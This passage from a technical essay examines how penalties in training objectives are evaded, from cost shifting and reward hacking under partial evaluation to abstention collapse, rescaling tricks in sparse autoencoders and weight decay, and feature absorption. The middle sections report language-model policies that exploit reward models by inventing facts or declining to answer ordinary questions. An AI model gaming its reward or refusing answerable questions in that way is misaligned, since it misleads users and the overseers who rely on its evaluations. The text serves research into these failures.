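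The change is abrupt because each swap has the same effect on the objective, so if one swap improves it, they all do. No coefficient makes a compromise such as $x = 5$ the only optimum, since at exactly 0.2 all the mixtures tie. This resembles the cosine example from Ramirez and colleagues, in which raising the coefficient moved the solution from one end of its range to the other.

The shift is gradual if each additional unit of $u$ harms the task more than the last. For example, if the marginal loss is $0.1 + 0.01u$, the shift still begins at $\lambda = 0.2$, but the total cost is 12.5 at $\lambda = 0.3$ and 15 at $\lambda = 0.4$, and it reaches 20 at $\lambda = 0.6$ and stays there. A model that handles many kinds of prompts may also change gradually, because each kind can have its own threshold.

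Length penalties have such thresholds. *PACE* (2026) derives a limit on the penalty coefficient above which a model scores higher by giving up on a question than by solving it. This limit is inversely proportional to the length of the shortest correct solution. If a correct answer earns 1 and an empty one earns 0, the limit is 0.005 per token for a problem that needs 200 tokens, but only 0.0005 for one that needs 2,000. A single coefficient is therefore either too high for the hard problems or too low to have much effect on the easy ones.

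Some penalties have a threshold of zero, meaning that any positive weight exceeds it. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* tested a penalty on the length of wrong answers at weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, alongside a reward of weight 0.3 for brevity in correct answers. Training collapsed at all three penalty weights: reasoning became very short and accuracy fell at least 5% below its peak. At 0.01, the collapse had begun by step 800. Training was stable without the penalty on wrong answers. One possible reason, based on the arithmetic above, is that a wrong answer has no task reward to lose, so shortening it increases total reward at any positive weight. The model can then learn to shorten its reasoning even on questions it would have answered correctly with more reasoning.

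### The incentive model applied to language models

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI training. They describe the quality of an answer by $N$ dimensions, and the evaluator covers only $K$ of them. The model divides a fixed budget of computation among all $N$, with diminishing returns in each. Its behavior reflects a mixture of the evaluator's weights and the designer's true weights, since training may have taught it some of what the designer wants.

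With two equally important dimensions, a budget of 10, and returns that grow with the square root of effort, the ideal division is 5 and 5. If the evaluator scores only one dimension, with a weight of 1, and the objective is an equal mixture of true value and the evaluator's score, the model gives 8 to the scored dimension and 2 to the other. Tripling the evaluator's weight changes the split to about 9.4 and 0.6. Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, every unevaluated dimension gets less effort than it ideally should.

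Wang and Huang use the fact that a reward model is a known function, usually a differentiable one. A designer can therefore calculate how strongly it responds to each dimension, which economists studying human workers can rarely do. Dividing the weight that drives the model's behavior by the designer's true weight gives a "distortion index" for that dimension. The index is meant to predict, before deployment, where a model will do too much and where it will do too little. Wang and Huang leave the experimental tests to future work.

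They also argue that the problem grows as models get more tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If half the pairs interact, ten tools add at least 33 dimensions and twenty add at least 115. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of dimensions that is evaluated shrinks toward zero.

A single score for the final result can cover every quality or leave out many, depending on which qualities it responds to and how strongly. Wang and Huang argue that a single number gives feedback on only one dimension. That can't be right as stated, because the designer's true objective in their own model is also a single number, a weighted sum of all $N$ qualities, and a model that maximized it would divide its effort perfectly.

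Their main result, which they call "inevitability of distortion", also depends on how they set up the budget. Every dimension draws on the same fixed supply of effort and benefits only from its own share, so any two dimensions are substitutes by construction. They acknowledge that effort on one dimension may improve another, and say that this weakens the distortion without eliminating it, but their proof does not cover that case. They also measure distortion against an ideal allocation, so an unmeasured quality can count as distorted even if it improved during training, in which case no cost has shifted onto it.

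### Complements, and costs that nobody pays for

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), which studies systems that combine the outputs of several models, likens Holmstrom and Milgrom's substitutes and complements to the way qualities of an output constrain one another. A penalty on one of two complements helps with both. Suppose every unit the model writes takes the user half a unit of work to read, so that $u = x/2$. Cutting $x$ from 14 to 10 also cuts $u$ from 7 to 5. The penalty understates the benefit to the designer because it doesn't measure the drop in $u$.

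Whether two costs are substitutes can depend on how far optimization has gone, because $c_{12}$ describes only one point. This may be why the link between brevity and correctness weakened during training in *Implicit Compression Regularization*. Removing repetition makes an answer both shorter and easier to follow. Once the repetition is gone, the next cut may remove a step the reader needed, so a designer who checks for complements at the start of training has to check again near the end.

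An unmeasured fault also does not always grow. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against learned reward models and used larger reward models as a stand-in for true quality. Neither training reward model checked facts. One, built on a Qwen model, gave higher scores to confident details. The policies trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before this training. The other, built on a Llama model, gave higher scores to displays of diligence. Its policies invented details in only 17% and 30% of tests, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

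Both reward models also failed to detect when a policy adopted a wrong answer that the user had suggested. This fault stayed at about its original level throughout training. Neither reward model gave extra reward for it, so a policy could not increase its reward by doing it more. These are exploits of a task term, but the result is also relevant to penalties. A designer checking for a cost shift should look for unmeasured costs whose increase lowers the measured one, which are far fewer than all the costs the penalty omits.

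### Limits on the unmeasured cost

In the threshold example, the unmeasured cost $u$ could rise to 20. If users will do at most 8 units of work before they give up on the model, then above the threshold $u$ stops at 8 and $x$ at 6, for a total cost of 14 instead of 20. The shift begins at the same coefficient and still raises the total above its initial 10, but increasing the coefficient further does not raise the total again.

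Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems likewise guarantee a very bad outcome only when at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. If diversity and well-being in the recommendation example cannot go below 4, optimizing for revenue and engagement leaves a total utility of about 19.7, just below the maximum of 20. Such a limit protects the designer only if it holds under optimization. Users who tolerated 8 units of extra work last year might tolerate more once they depend on the system.

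### Whether training reaches the shift

All of these models assume that the optimizer finds the best available option. Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, called Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper a nice formalization of several important points, but doubted that maximizing expected utility is a good model of how AI systems behave by default. Training makes many small adjustments and may stop long before it reaches an optimum.

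An optimizer can also get stuck before it shifts any work to the user. Suppose the first 4 units of the user's work replace nothing, because the user has to read up on the problem first. Leaving everything to the user then takes 24 units and loses 2.4 of task value, which still improves the objective at any coefficient above 0.24. But the first small step in that direction loses task value and saves nothing, so a method that follows the local slope stays at $u = 0$, even at a coefficient of 1. Reinforcement learning can get past this point only if the policy happens to sample a response that shifts enough work to improve the objective, so a shift that never appears in one training run may appear in a longer run or one with more exploration.

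Limited optimization can even be useful. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that pursues a flawed proxy while a KL term keeps it close to a harmless starting policy. They prove, under a mild condition, that however little information a proxy is allowed to carry about the true objective, some proxy within that limit does better than the starting policy at some strength of optimization. The theorem does not give a method for finding that proxy or that strength.

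The experiments by Wang and colleagues are consistent with this account. Between 41% and 66% of the policies' final gain in reward was not matched by a gain in true quality, yet true quality leveled off instead of collapsing. The researchers attribute this to the KL penalty. In single runs with different KL coefficients, true quality ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak when the coefficient was 0.001, and at most 0.007 below when it was 0.01 or 0.05. The runs lasted 600 steps, far short of the unlimited optimization in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems.

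Gradient training can fall short of ideal optimization without being safer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines a rule that gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. An ideal optimizer answers whenever its chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A model that answers everything and is right 70% of the time has an average score of $0.7 - 0.3\lambda$, which is negative when $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.3. Gradient training can then push the model toward declining every question, including those it would almost certainly get right. A model that declines everything gives no wrong answers, but its users have to get all their answers elsewhere.

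This happens because the model's decisions about different questions share parameters, so learning not to answer the many questions not worth answering also makes it less likely to answer the rest. Once the model has nearly stopped answering, training does little to reverse the change. If it answers with probability $p$, a small change in the underlying parameter changes that probability in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$. The reward gradient and the KL penalty's pull toward the original model both shrink by this factor. Che and colleagues saw the collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. In a single run with 7 billion parameters, the model eventually recovered.

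They also found that the effective penalty during training may differ from the one the designer sets. A common method divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If only one response in a group of eight attempts an answer, and it is wrong, it receives about −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5, because the larger penalty also increases the standard deviation. When answers are this rare, training behaves as if the penalty were 1 and favors answering any question the model gets right more than half the time. If the stated penalty is 4.5, answering a question the model gets right 60% of the time loses 1.2 points on average, but training still favors it.

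## Rescaling that lowers the penalty and leaves the function unchanged

Many networks contain pairs of weights that an optimizer can rescale in opposite directions without changing any output. This can lower a penalty on those weights or on the activations between them. Because the rescaling doesn't increase any other term in the loss, lowering the penalty's coefficient does not prevent it. In a sparse autoencoder, rescaling can bring an L1 penalty almost to zero. In an ordinary network, it makes weight decay act as a different penalty or, if the network has normalization layers, as a control on how fast it learns.

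### The L1 penalty in a sparse autoencoder

A standard sparse autoencoder computes each activation as

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

where $e_i$ is the latent's encoder direction, $b_i$ is an offset, and ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Dividing the input of a ReLU by a positive constant $c$ divides its output by $c$. If the optimizer divides $e_i$ and $b_i$ by $c$ and multiplies the decoder direction $d_i$ by $c$, the latent contributes

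$$\frac{f_i}{c} \cdot (c\, d_i) = f_i\, d_i$$

For every input, the reconstruction and the active latents stay the same, but the L1 penalty on this latent is $c$ times smaller.

Suppose the activation is 2 and the decoder direction has length 1. Rescaling with $c = 100$ reduces the activation to 0.02 and increases the decoder length to 100. The contribution still has length 2, but the penalty drops from $2\lambda$ to $0.02\lambda$. Because the objective doesn't penalize the decoder's length, increasing $c$ always lowers the objective further, and there is no best value.

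Once every decoder norm is 100, the penalty works as if the coefficient were $\lambda/100$, and a weaker coefficient lets more latents become active. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, autoencoders trained on a one-layer language model had about 20 active latents on average with a coefficient of 10 and about 100 with a coefficient of 2. Raising $\lambda$ to compensate does not help for long, because the optimizer can raise $c$ again.

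The problem also affects penalties other than L1. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) shows that rescaling can make any smooth penalty with its minimum at zero arbitrarily small, and that deeper decoders generally have the same problem. The paper proposes penalizing the decoder weights as well, so that a larger decoder norm also adds to the loss.

### Fixing the norms or including them in the penalty

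The older fix holds every decoder norm at one, which rules out any $c$ other than 1. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) use this constraint in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, following earlier work at Anthropic. One way to impose it is to divide each decoder direction by its norm after every training step. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Aligned Training* that this requires careful synchronization with Adam, a common optimizer that bases its steps on running averages of past gradients.

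In April 2024, Anthropic instead let the norms vary and changed the penalty to

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

Rescaling leaves each term unchanged, because $(f_i/c)(c\lVert d_i \rVert) = f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$. In the example, $2 \times 1$ and $0.02 \times 100$ both equal 2. Each term is the length of the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction, regardless of how that length is split between $f_i$ and $\lVert d_i \rVert$.

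Both repairs have the same best achievable objective. To simplify later analysis, Anthropic converts a trained autoencoder by multiplying each latent's encoder weights by its decoder norm and dividing its decoder direction by that norm. The converted network has unit-norm decoder directions and makes the same predictions, and its plain L1 penalty equals the original's norm-weighted penalty. The repairs can still give different results in practice because training takes a different path under each.

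Anthropic's researchers believed this was the most important change since their previous published setup. Fewer than 1% of latents were "dead" at the end of training, meaning they had not activated on 10 million samples, and the researchers no longer needed special methods to revive them. Large autoencoders trained with the old setup had often ended up with many dead or nearly identical latents. With the new setup, the loss kept falling as the number of latents rose into the millions. However, the researchers had not tested every part of the new setup separately, and they asked readers to treat the notes like preliminary results shared by a colleague at a lab meeting.

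Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared the two penalties more closely in *Jumping Ahead*. They trained one type of autoencoder with each penalty and had to reinitialize dead latents periodically with plain L1, but not with the norm-weighted version. However, Brzozowski and Chung used the norm-weighted penalty throughout and still found about 20% dead latents in standard autoencoders with roughly 4,000 latents. They attribute this to the fact that a latent's encoder and decoder directions can differ. When they forced the inner product $e_i \cdot d_i$ to equal one, almost no latents died. Rescaling doesn't change this inner product, so the norm-weighted penalty could not have fixed the problem.

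Some penalties are unaffected by certain kinds of rescaling but can be lowered by others. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) divides the L1 norm of the activations on an input by their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. For two activations of 2, the ratio is about 1.41, and it doesn't change if both shrink a hundredfold. If only one shrinks, to 0.02, the ratio falls to about 1.01. The ratio alone therefore would not prevent an optimizer from lowering the penalty by rescaling latents one at a time. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses a similar ratio but computes it for one latent across many inputs, so rescaling that latent doesn't change the ratio.

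Decoder norms also matter when researchers use a trained autoencoder to change a model's behavior by adding a latent's direction to the model's activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns that setting a latent to 1 in two different autoencoders may not have equally strong effects, and recommends recording the norms.

### Why activations still shrink

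Neither repair makes the activations accurate. Suppose a latent with a decoder norm of one needs an activation of 2 for perfect reconstruction. The optimizer minimizes

$$(f - 2)^2 + \lambda f$$

which gives $f = 2 - \lambda/2$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the activation is 1.75. The squared error rises by 0.0625, but the penalty falls by 0.125. A latent that needs an activation of only 0.2 goes to zero, because the penalty would lower it by 0.25. The norm-weighted penalty has the same effect on $f\lVert d \rVert$, and Anthropic listed this shrinkage as a problem that its new setup had not solved.

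Shrinkage is a bias, like the underestimated coefficients under an L2 penalty. It is not a cost shift, because when shrinkage lowers the penalty, only the reconstruction error increases. Unlike rescaling, shrinkage also weakens in proportion to $\lambda$, so halving $\lambda$ halves the gap between 1.75 and 2.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage with a number that is 1 when reconstructions are the right size and below 1 when they are systematically too small. In standard autoencoders, it was below 1 and fell further as $\lambda$ rose. In their alternative, the gated autoencoder, one part of the encoder determines which latents are active and another sets the size of the activations. The L1 penalty applies only to the first part. This design brought the number to about 1, and at many of the places they tested in the models, gated autoencoders needed half as many active latents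 for comparable accuracy.

Correcting the sizes accounted for less than half of that improvement. The researchers also took a trained standard autoencoder, froze its directions, and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. This eliminated the shrinkage but left most of the gap in accuracy. The L1 penalty seems to have also given the standard autoencoder worse encoder and decoder directions.

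*Jumping Ahead* avoids the problem by directly penalizing L0, the number of active latents. Its autoencoders set a latent's activation to zero when it falls below that latent's threshold, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a way to estimate how moving the threshold would change the expected loss. The size of an activation doesn't affect the count, so neither rescaling nor shrinkage can lower the penalty, but merging several concepts into one latent still can.

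### Weight decay in ReLU networks

Weight decay is an L2 penalty on the weights of a network, or a closely related rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Designers traditionally add it to keep the network from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

Consider two weights in series, with a ReLU between them, so that an input $x$ produces the output $b \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(ax)$. Multiplying $a$ by a positive constant and dividing $b$ by it leaves the output unchanged. The product $ab$ stays the same, but the penalty $(a^2 + b^2)/2$ changes. Because $(|a| - |b|)^2$ cannot be negative,

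$$\frac{a^2 + b^2}{2} \geq |ab|$$

with equality when the two weights are the same size. Weights of 4 and 1 have a penalty of 8.5, and weights of 2 and 2 have a penalty of 4, although the function is the same.

Rescaling can lower the penalty by 4.5 here, to 4, but no further. Both weights are penalized, so shrinking one and growing the other eventually increases the total. To get below 4, the optimizer has to reduce $|ab|$, which changes what the network computes. The penalty still works after rescaling, but it effectively applies to $|ab|$ instead of the squared weights.

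Training moves toward this balance by itself. If $L$ is the task loss as a function of the product $p = ab$, and the steps are very small, the weights change at the rates $-bL'(p) - \lambda a$ and $-aL'(p) - \lambda b$. The task loss then has equal effects on $a^2$ and $b^2$, which cancel in the difference:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(a^2 - b^2) = -2\lambda\,(a^2 - b^2)$$

For weights of 4 and 1, the difference starts at 15 and decays exponentially, whatever the task is.

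A penalty on $|ab|$ can bring the product to exactly zero, which an L2 penalty on a single weight typically does not. Suppose the best fit without a penalty is 0.2 and the penalty coefficient is 0.5. For a single weight, minimizing $(w - 0.2)^2 + 0.25w^2$ gives 0.16. For two weights in series with product $p$, minimizing $(p - 0.2)^2 + 0.5|p|$ gives 0. The same calculation gave zero for the weak latent in the sparse autoencoder.

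In *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, Parhi and Nowak (2023) extend the result to whole networks. At any solution of a training problem with weight decay, the incoming and outgoing weights of each ReLU unit have the same norm. In a network with one hidden layer, weight decay then amounts to penalizing the product of these two norms, summed over all units. This penalty favors solutions in which many units have zero weights and so do nothing. Parhi and Nowak call this the "secret sparsity of weight decay" and trace an early version of the result to 1998. Designers who wanted small weights everywhere get a network with fewer working units, which may not suit their purpose.

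The attention layers of language models, which control how information moves between tokens, have a similar structure because they multiply pairs of weight matrices directly. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove that weight decay on two such matrices has the same local minima as a penalty on the nuclear norm of their product. The nuclear norm is the sum of the product's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions. In a simple linear case with a coefficient of 0.4, singular values of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The same decay on a single matrix would divide all three by 1.4, so none would reach zero.

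The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. Kobayashi and colleagues found that weight decay reduced the rank of these products in trained language and vision models, and that this could harm language models. They also found advantages in exempting attention layers from the common decay setting. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) later found that the products had nearly full rank at the default coefficient of 0.1, while a coefficient of 1.0 cut the rank of one of them by about half. The study also suggests that lower rank may help a model adapt to later training, so the unintended penalty is not necessarily harmful.

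### The path norm

Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, work with a measure of a ReLU network's size that rescaling cannot change. For every path from an input to an output, they multiply the weights along the path, and then they take a norm of all these products:

$$\phi_p(w) = \left( \sum_{\text{paths}} \; \prod_{k} |w_k|^p \right)^{1/p}$$

If the optimizer multiplies a unit's incoming weights by $c$ and divides its outgoing weights by $c$, the two factors cancel along every path through the unit. For example, a network with one input, one output and two hidden units might have weights of 4 and 1 along one path and 1 and 3 along the other. The products are 4 and 3, so $\phi_1$ is 7 and $\phi_2$ is 5. The weight-decay penalty is 13.5 for these weights, and the best possible rescaling lowers it to 7, the same as $\phi_1$. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*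 (2023) states the general result that any solution of the weight-decay problem also solves a path-norm problem.

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but a program can compute the norm in one forward pass by accumulating the sums layer by layer.

A penalty that is invariant to rescaling does not make training invariant to it. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, 4 and 1, and a larger output would reduce the loss. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so with an input of 1, a step of size 0.1 changes the weights to 4.1 and 1.4 and raises the output from 4 to 5.74. A network with weights of 2 and 2 computes the same function, but the same step changes both weights to 2.2 and raises the output only to 4.84.

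Neyshabur and colleagues therefore designed an optimizer whose steps are also unaffected by rescaling. In image-classification experiments, starting from badly unbalanced weights considerably slowed two standard optimizers but made no difference to theirs. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) uses rescaling to move a network to an equivalent set of weights that trains better.

### Weight decay with normalization layers

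A normalization layer rescales the numbers that pass through it to a fixed spread, so its output stays the same if the weights that feed it double. The optimizer can therefore shrink these weights without growing any others to compensate, and the lower limit of $|ab|$ no longer applies. Van Laarhoven concluded in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) that weight decay does not make such a network's function simpler.

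It does affect how fast the network learns. Halving a weight vector $w$ doubles its gradient, and a step of any given size is also twice as large relative to the shorter vector. The direction of $w$, the only thing about it that affects the output, then turns four times as fast. van Laarhoven calls the resulting speed the effective learning rate. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the number that multiplies each step, it is

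$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

Adam corrects for the size of the gradient, so its effective learning rate is $\eta / \lVert w \rVert$, and halving the weights only doubles that rate.

During training, random variation in the gradients increases the norm of the weights, while decay reduces it. In van Laarhoven's simple model of plain gradient descent, the two effects balance when the norm is proportional to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$, which makes the effective learning rate proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. Quadrupling the decay coefficient $\lambda$ would then double the effective learning rate. In experiments on small images, test error stayed roughly constant across combinations of $\eta$ and $\lambda$ with the same effective learning rate. When van Laarhoven reset the weights to norm 1 after every step, the decay coefficient had almost no effect except at large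 values.

Weight decay can still improve a normalized network's performance on new data. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) found that in networks with batch normalization, a common type of normalization layer, nearly all of this benefit came from a higher effective learning rate. Without decay, the growing weights cut the effective rate by a factor of 10 over the first 50 passes through the data. A higher rate makes training noisier, which can reduce overfitting. The designer may therefore still get the intended benefit, but it comes from faster, noisier learning, because the smaller weights don't simplify the function.

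Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained one model with a decay coefficient of 0.1 and another without decay, and adjusted only the second model's learning rate so that the effective rates matched. The two loss curves differed by 0.0048 on average, less than the 0.011 to 0.016 difference from changing only the random seed in a representative setup. In its effect on training loss, the penalty on large weights acted almost entirely as a learning-rate schedule.

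Exact scale invariance does not fully explain the result. In language models, some information bypasses the normalization layers, so scaling the weights changes the output somewhat. When Liu and colleagues removed one kind of normalization from a small model, the average mismatch between runs with equal effective rates rose from 0.0023 to 0.0052. When they also fixed the learned scale factors in the remaining normalization layers, the mismatch rose to 0.018, even though fixing these factors brings the model closer to exact invariance. They leave the reason open.

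The steady balance in van Laarhoven's model may not always occur either. *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (2026) solves a small normalized regression model exactly and finds that the balance between growth and decay is unstable with a constant learning rate, so the system repeatedly moves toward it and away again.

Designers can prevent the weights from shrinking by fixing their norms, as van Laarhoven suggested. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) does this for language models with Hyperball, which fixes the norm of each weight matrix and of each update, so the designer sets the relative step size directly. But this also removes the changes in effective learning rate that weight decay produced. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) compares weight decay with fixed norms under two common learning-rate schedules. Fixed norms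 gave a lower final loss when the learning rate followed a cosine curve, but a substantially higher one when it stayed constant for most of training and then fell.

### When a norm constraint cancels a weight penalty

Fixing each decoder direction at norm 1 protects an L1 penalty from rescaling, but it can disable another penalty in the same objective. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added an L2 penalty on encoder and decoder weights to make autoencoders more consistent across training runs. They point out that unit-norm decoders neutralize the decoder part of this penalty. If an autoencoder has 1,568 latents, for example, the squared decoder weights add up to 1,568 throughout training. Because this sum is constant, the penalty has no effect on the decoder and acts only on the encoder.

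The same L2 coefficient therefore has a different effect when the decoder norms are fixed. In a ReLU autoencoder with free decoder norms, an L2 penalty on both sets of weights would tend to balance the encoder and decoder norms, as in any ReLU network, and so would effectively penalize their product. With the decoder norms fixed, it penalizes the square of the encoder norm.

The encoder penalty still had a large effect. About 90% of latents collapsed in autoencoders that kept only the largest activations, had unit-norm decoders, and were trained on a language model with 70 million parameters. In one comparison, 1,699 of 16,384 latents remained usable. Among the remaining latents, the share that reappeared in runs with other random seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. When Jedryszek and Crook added a latent's direction to the model's activations to steer its text, the success rate rose from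 6.3% to 13.0% among latents with a valid description. They suspect that the penalty worked mostly by selecting fewer latents, but they did not compare the penalized autoencoders with an unpenalized one of that smaller size.

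## Sparse codes that save on active features by merging concepts

An autoencoder can lower its number of active latents by encoding one concept in another concept's latent. The resulting code is sparse and may reconstruct every activation perfectly, but it defeats the purpose of the penalty, which was to give researchers latents that each stand for one recognizable thing.

### Feature absorption

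Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed this on synthetic data whose true features they knew. They built activation vectors from four features, each a direction that stood for one concept and was at right angles to the others. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, a small autoencoder with an L1 penalty learned one latent for each. The researchers then made one of the rarer features, the child, occur only when the common one, its parent, was also present. Text has many such pairs. For example, every token for "short" also starts with S.

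The autoencoder learned a different code for this pair. The child's latent took on a decoder direction that combined both features, and the parent's latent became inactive whenever the child was present. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. If decoder directions have length 1, the activations of the parent's and child's latents are:

| Input contains | Share of inputs | Separate latents | Merged latents |
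|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Parent only | 20% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1 and 1 | 0 and $\sqrt{2}$ |

The code with separate latents has an average of 0.30 active per input, and the code with merged latents has 0.25. Merging also lowers the L1 penalty, from 0.30 to $0.20 + 0.05\sqrt{2} \approx 0.27$. Both codes reconstruct every input perfectly. Weighting the L1 penalty by decoder norms keeps rescaling from lowering it, but gives the same 0.30 and 0.27, so it does not prevent absorption.

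On the inputs that actually occur, absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without increasing reconstruction error, so it improves the objective at any positive sparsity coefficient. But it also adds exceptions to the parent latent's apparent meaning, because the latent is now inactive on one in five of the inputs that contain the parent concept. A researcher who reads only the passages on which the latent is active will see nothing wrong and will label it with the parent concept.

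Training can also reach the merged code gradually. Chanin and colleagues prove that the child's latent can take over any fraction of the parent's contribution without harming reconstruction, and that the L1 penalty falls steadily as this fraction rises. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) finds that separate latents for a parent and child are unstable under the training objective unless their directions align perfectly. Absorption makes the pair stable by making the two latents mutually exclusive, like "short" and "starts with S but is not 'short'".

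Results on synthetic data depend on the setup, however. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports results that differ from those of earlier absorption experiments. Possible explanations include its denser data, with about eight features active at once, and its stricter numerical definition of a merged latent.

### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in autoencoders trained on real language models. One autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, had a latent that was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead. The second latent's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the first's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed about as much first-letter information.

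To test whether the model used this information, the researchers asked it for the first letter of "short" and set one latent at a time to zero. Zeroing the latent for "short" impaired the model's answer far more than zeroing any other. When they first removed the part of this latent that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, zeroing the rest had no significant effect.

They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones. It was more common in autoencoders with more latents and in sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts a case only if the letter's main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent clearly takes over. Absorption matters most when someone relies on a latent to catch every instance of something. For example, a latent that seems to detect deception might stay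 inactive in some deceptive cases, and examining the cases where it is active would not reveal which ones it missed.

### Wider dictionaries and shared directions

Merging can save active latents even when concepts don't form a hierarchy. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes latents for combinations, such as "red triangle", that replace separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Suppose a dataset contains three colors and three shapes. Separate concepts need six latents, with two active at a time, while combinations need nine, with one active at a time. Reconstruction can be equally good, and L0 is half as large. The dictionary is larger, but the penalty doesn't apply to inactive latents.

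Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe the extreme case of this in *SAEBench*. An infinitely wide autoencoder with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by using a separate latent for each, but a researcher would learn nothing from it about how the vectors are related. Karvonen and colleagues also tested more than 200 real autoencoders with up to about 65,000 latents. Absorption got worse with width in all seven designs, although only slightly in the nested design discussed below.

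An autoencoder can also merge in the opposite direction, by using one general latent in place of several specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyze a family of concepts such as apple, banana and pear, which share a "fruit" direction. If $k$ members of the family are present and $\alpha$ is the size of what distinguishes each one, using only the shared direction is cheaper than using one latent per member when the L0 coefficient exceeds

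$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

At this threshold, the penalty saved on $k-1$ latents equals $k\alpha^2$, the error from leaving out the distinguishing parts. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two members and about 0.31 for five. In synthetic experiments, the formula predicted the transition to within 15% in all 30 settings tested. Zhang and colleagues also call this kind of merging absorption, but it loses some accuracy, unlike the merging of "short" with "starts with S". It is therefore a substitution, and a low enough coefficient prevents it.

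### A penalty across samples

Standard sparsity penalties are computed on one input at a time. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, identify this as the cause of the problem. They state in a lemma that L1 penalties and TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations, both strictly favor absorption over separate latents when reconstruction is equally good. The lemma covers two concepts whose directions have length 1 and are at right angles, where one concept appears both alone and together with the other.

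For L1, let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the strengths of the parent and child on an input that contains both, and let the child's latent take over a fraction $\alpha$ of the parent. The sum of activations changes from $z_1 + z_2$ to

$$(1-\alpha)z_1 + \sqrt{(\alpha z_1)^2 + z_2^2}$$

This sum is smaller for any positive $\alpha$, because the longest side of a right triangle is shorter than the other two combined. With both strengths equal to 1, the sum falls from 2 to about 1.62 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\alpha = 1$. For TopK, there is a saving only at $\alpha = 1$, when the parent's latent becomes inactive and frees a place for another latent.

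The assumption of equal reconstruction is restrictive. A latent has one fixed decoder direction, so it can replace part of the parent exactly only if the parent and child always occur in the same proportion. When Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's strength, absorption became partial but persisted. The parent's latent was weakly active to correct the difference when both features had strength 1, with an activation of 0.22 instead of 1, and it was completely inactive when the parent's strength fell to 0.75.

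Jin and colleagues propose a penalty that compares activations across a batch of inputs. For each latent, they take the square root of the sum of its squared activations over the batch, then add the results for two latents with similar directions. In a batch of 100 inputs with the frequencies from the table, separate latents give $\sqrt{25} + \sqrt{5} \approx 7.24$ and merged ones give $\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10} \approx 7.63$. The L1 penalty on the same batch is 30 for separate latents and about 27 for merged ones, so merging lowers the L1 penalty but raises the new one.

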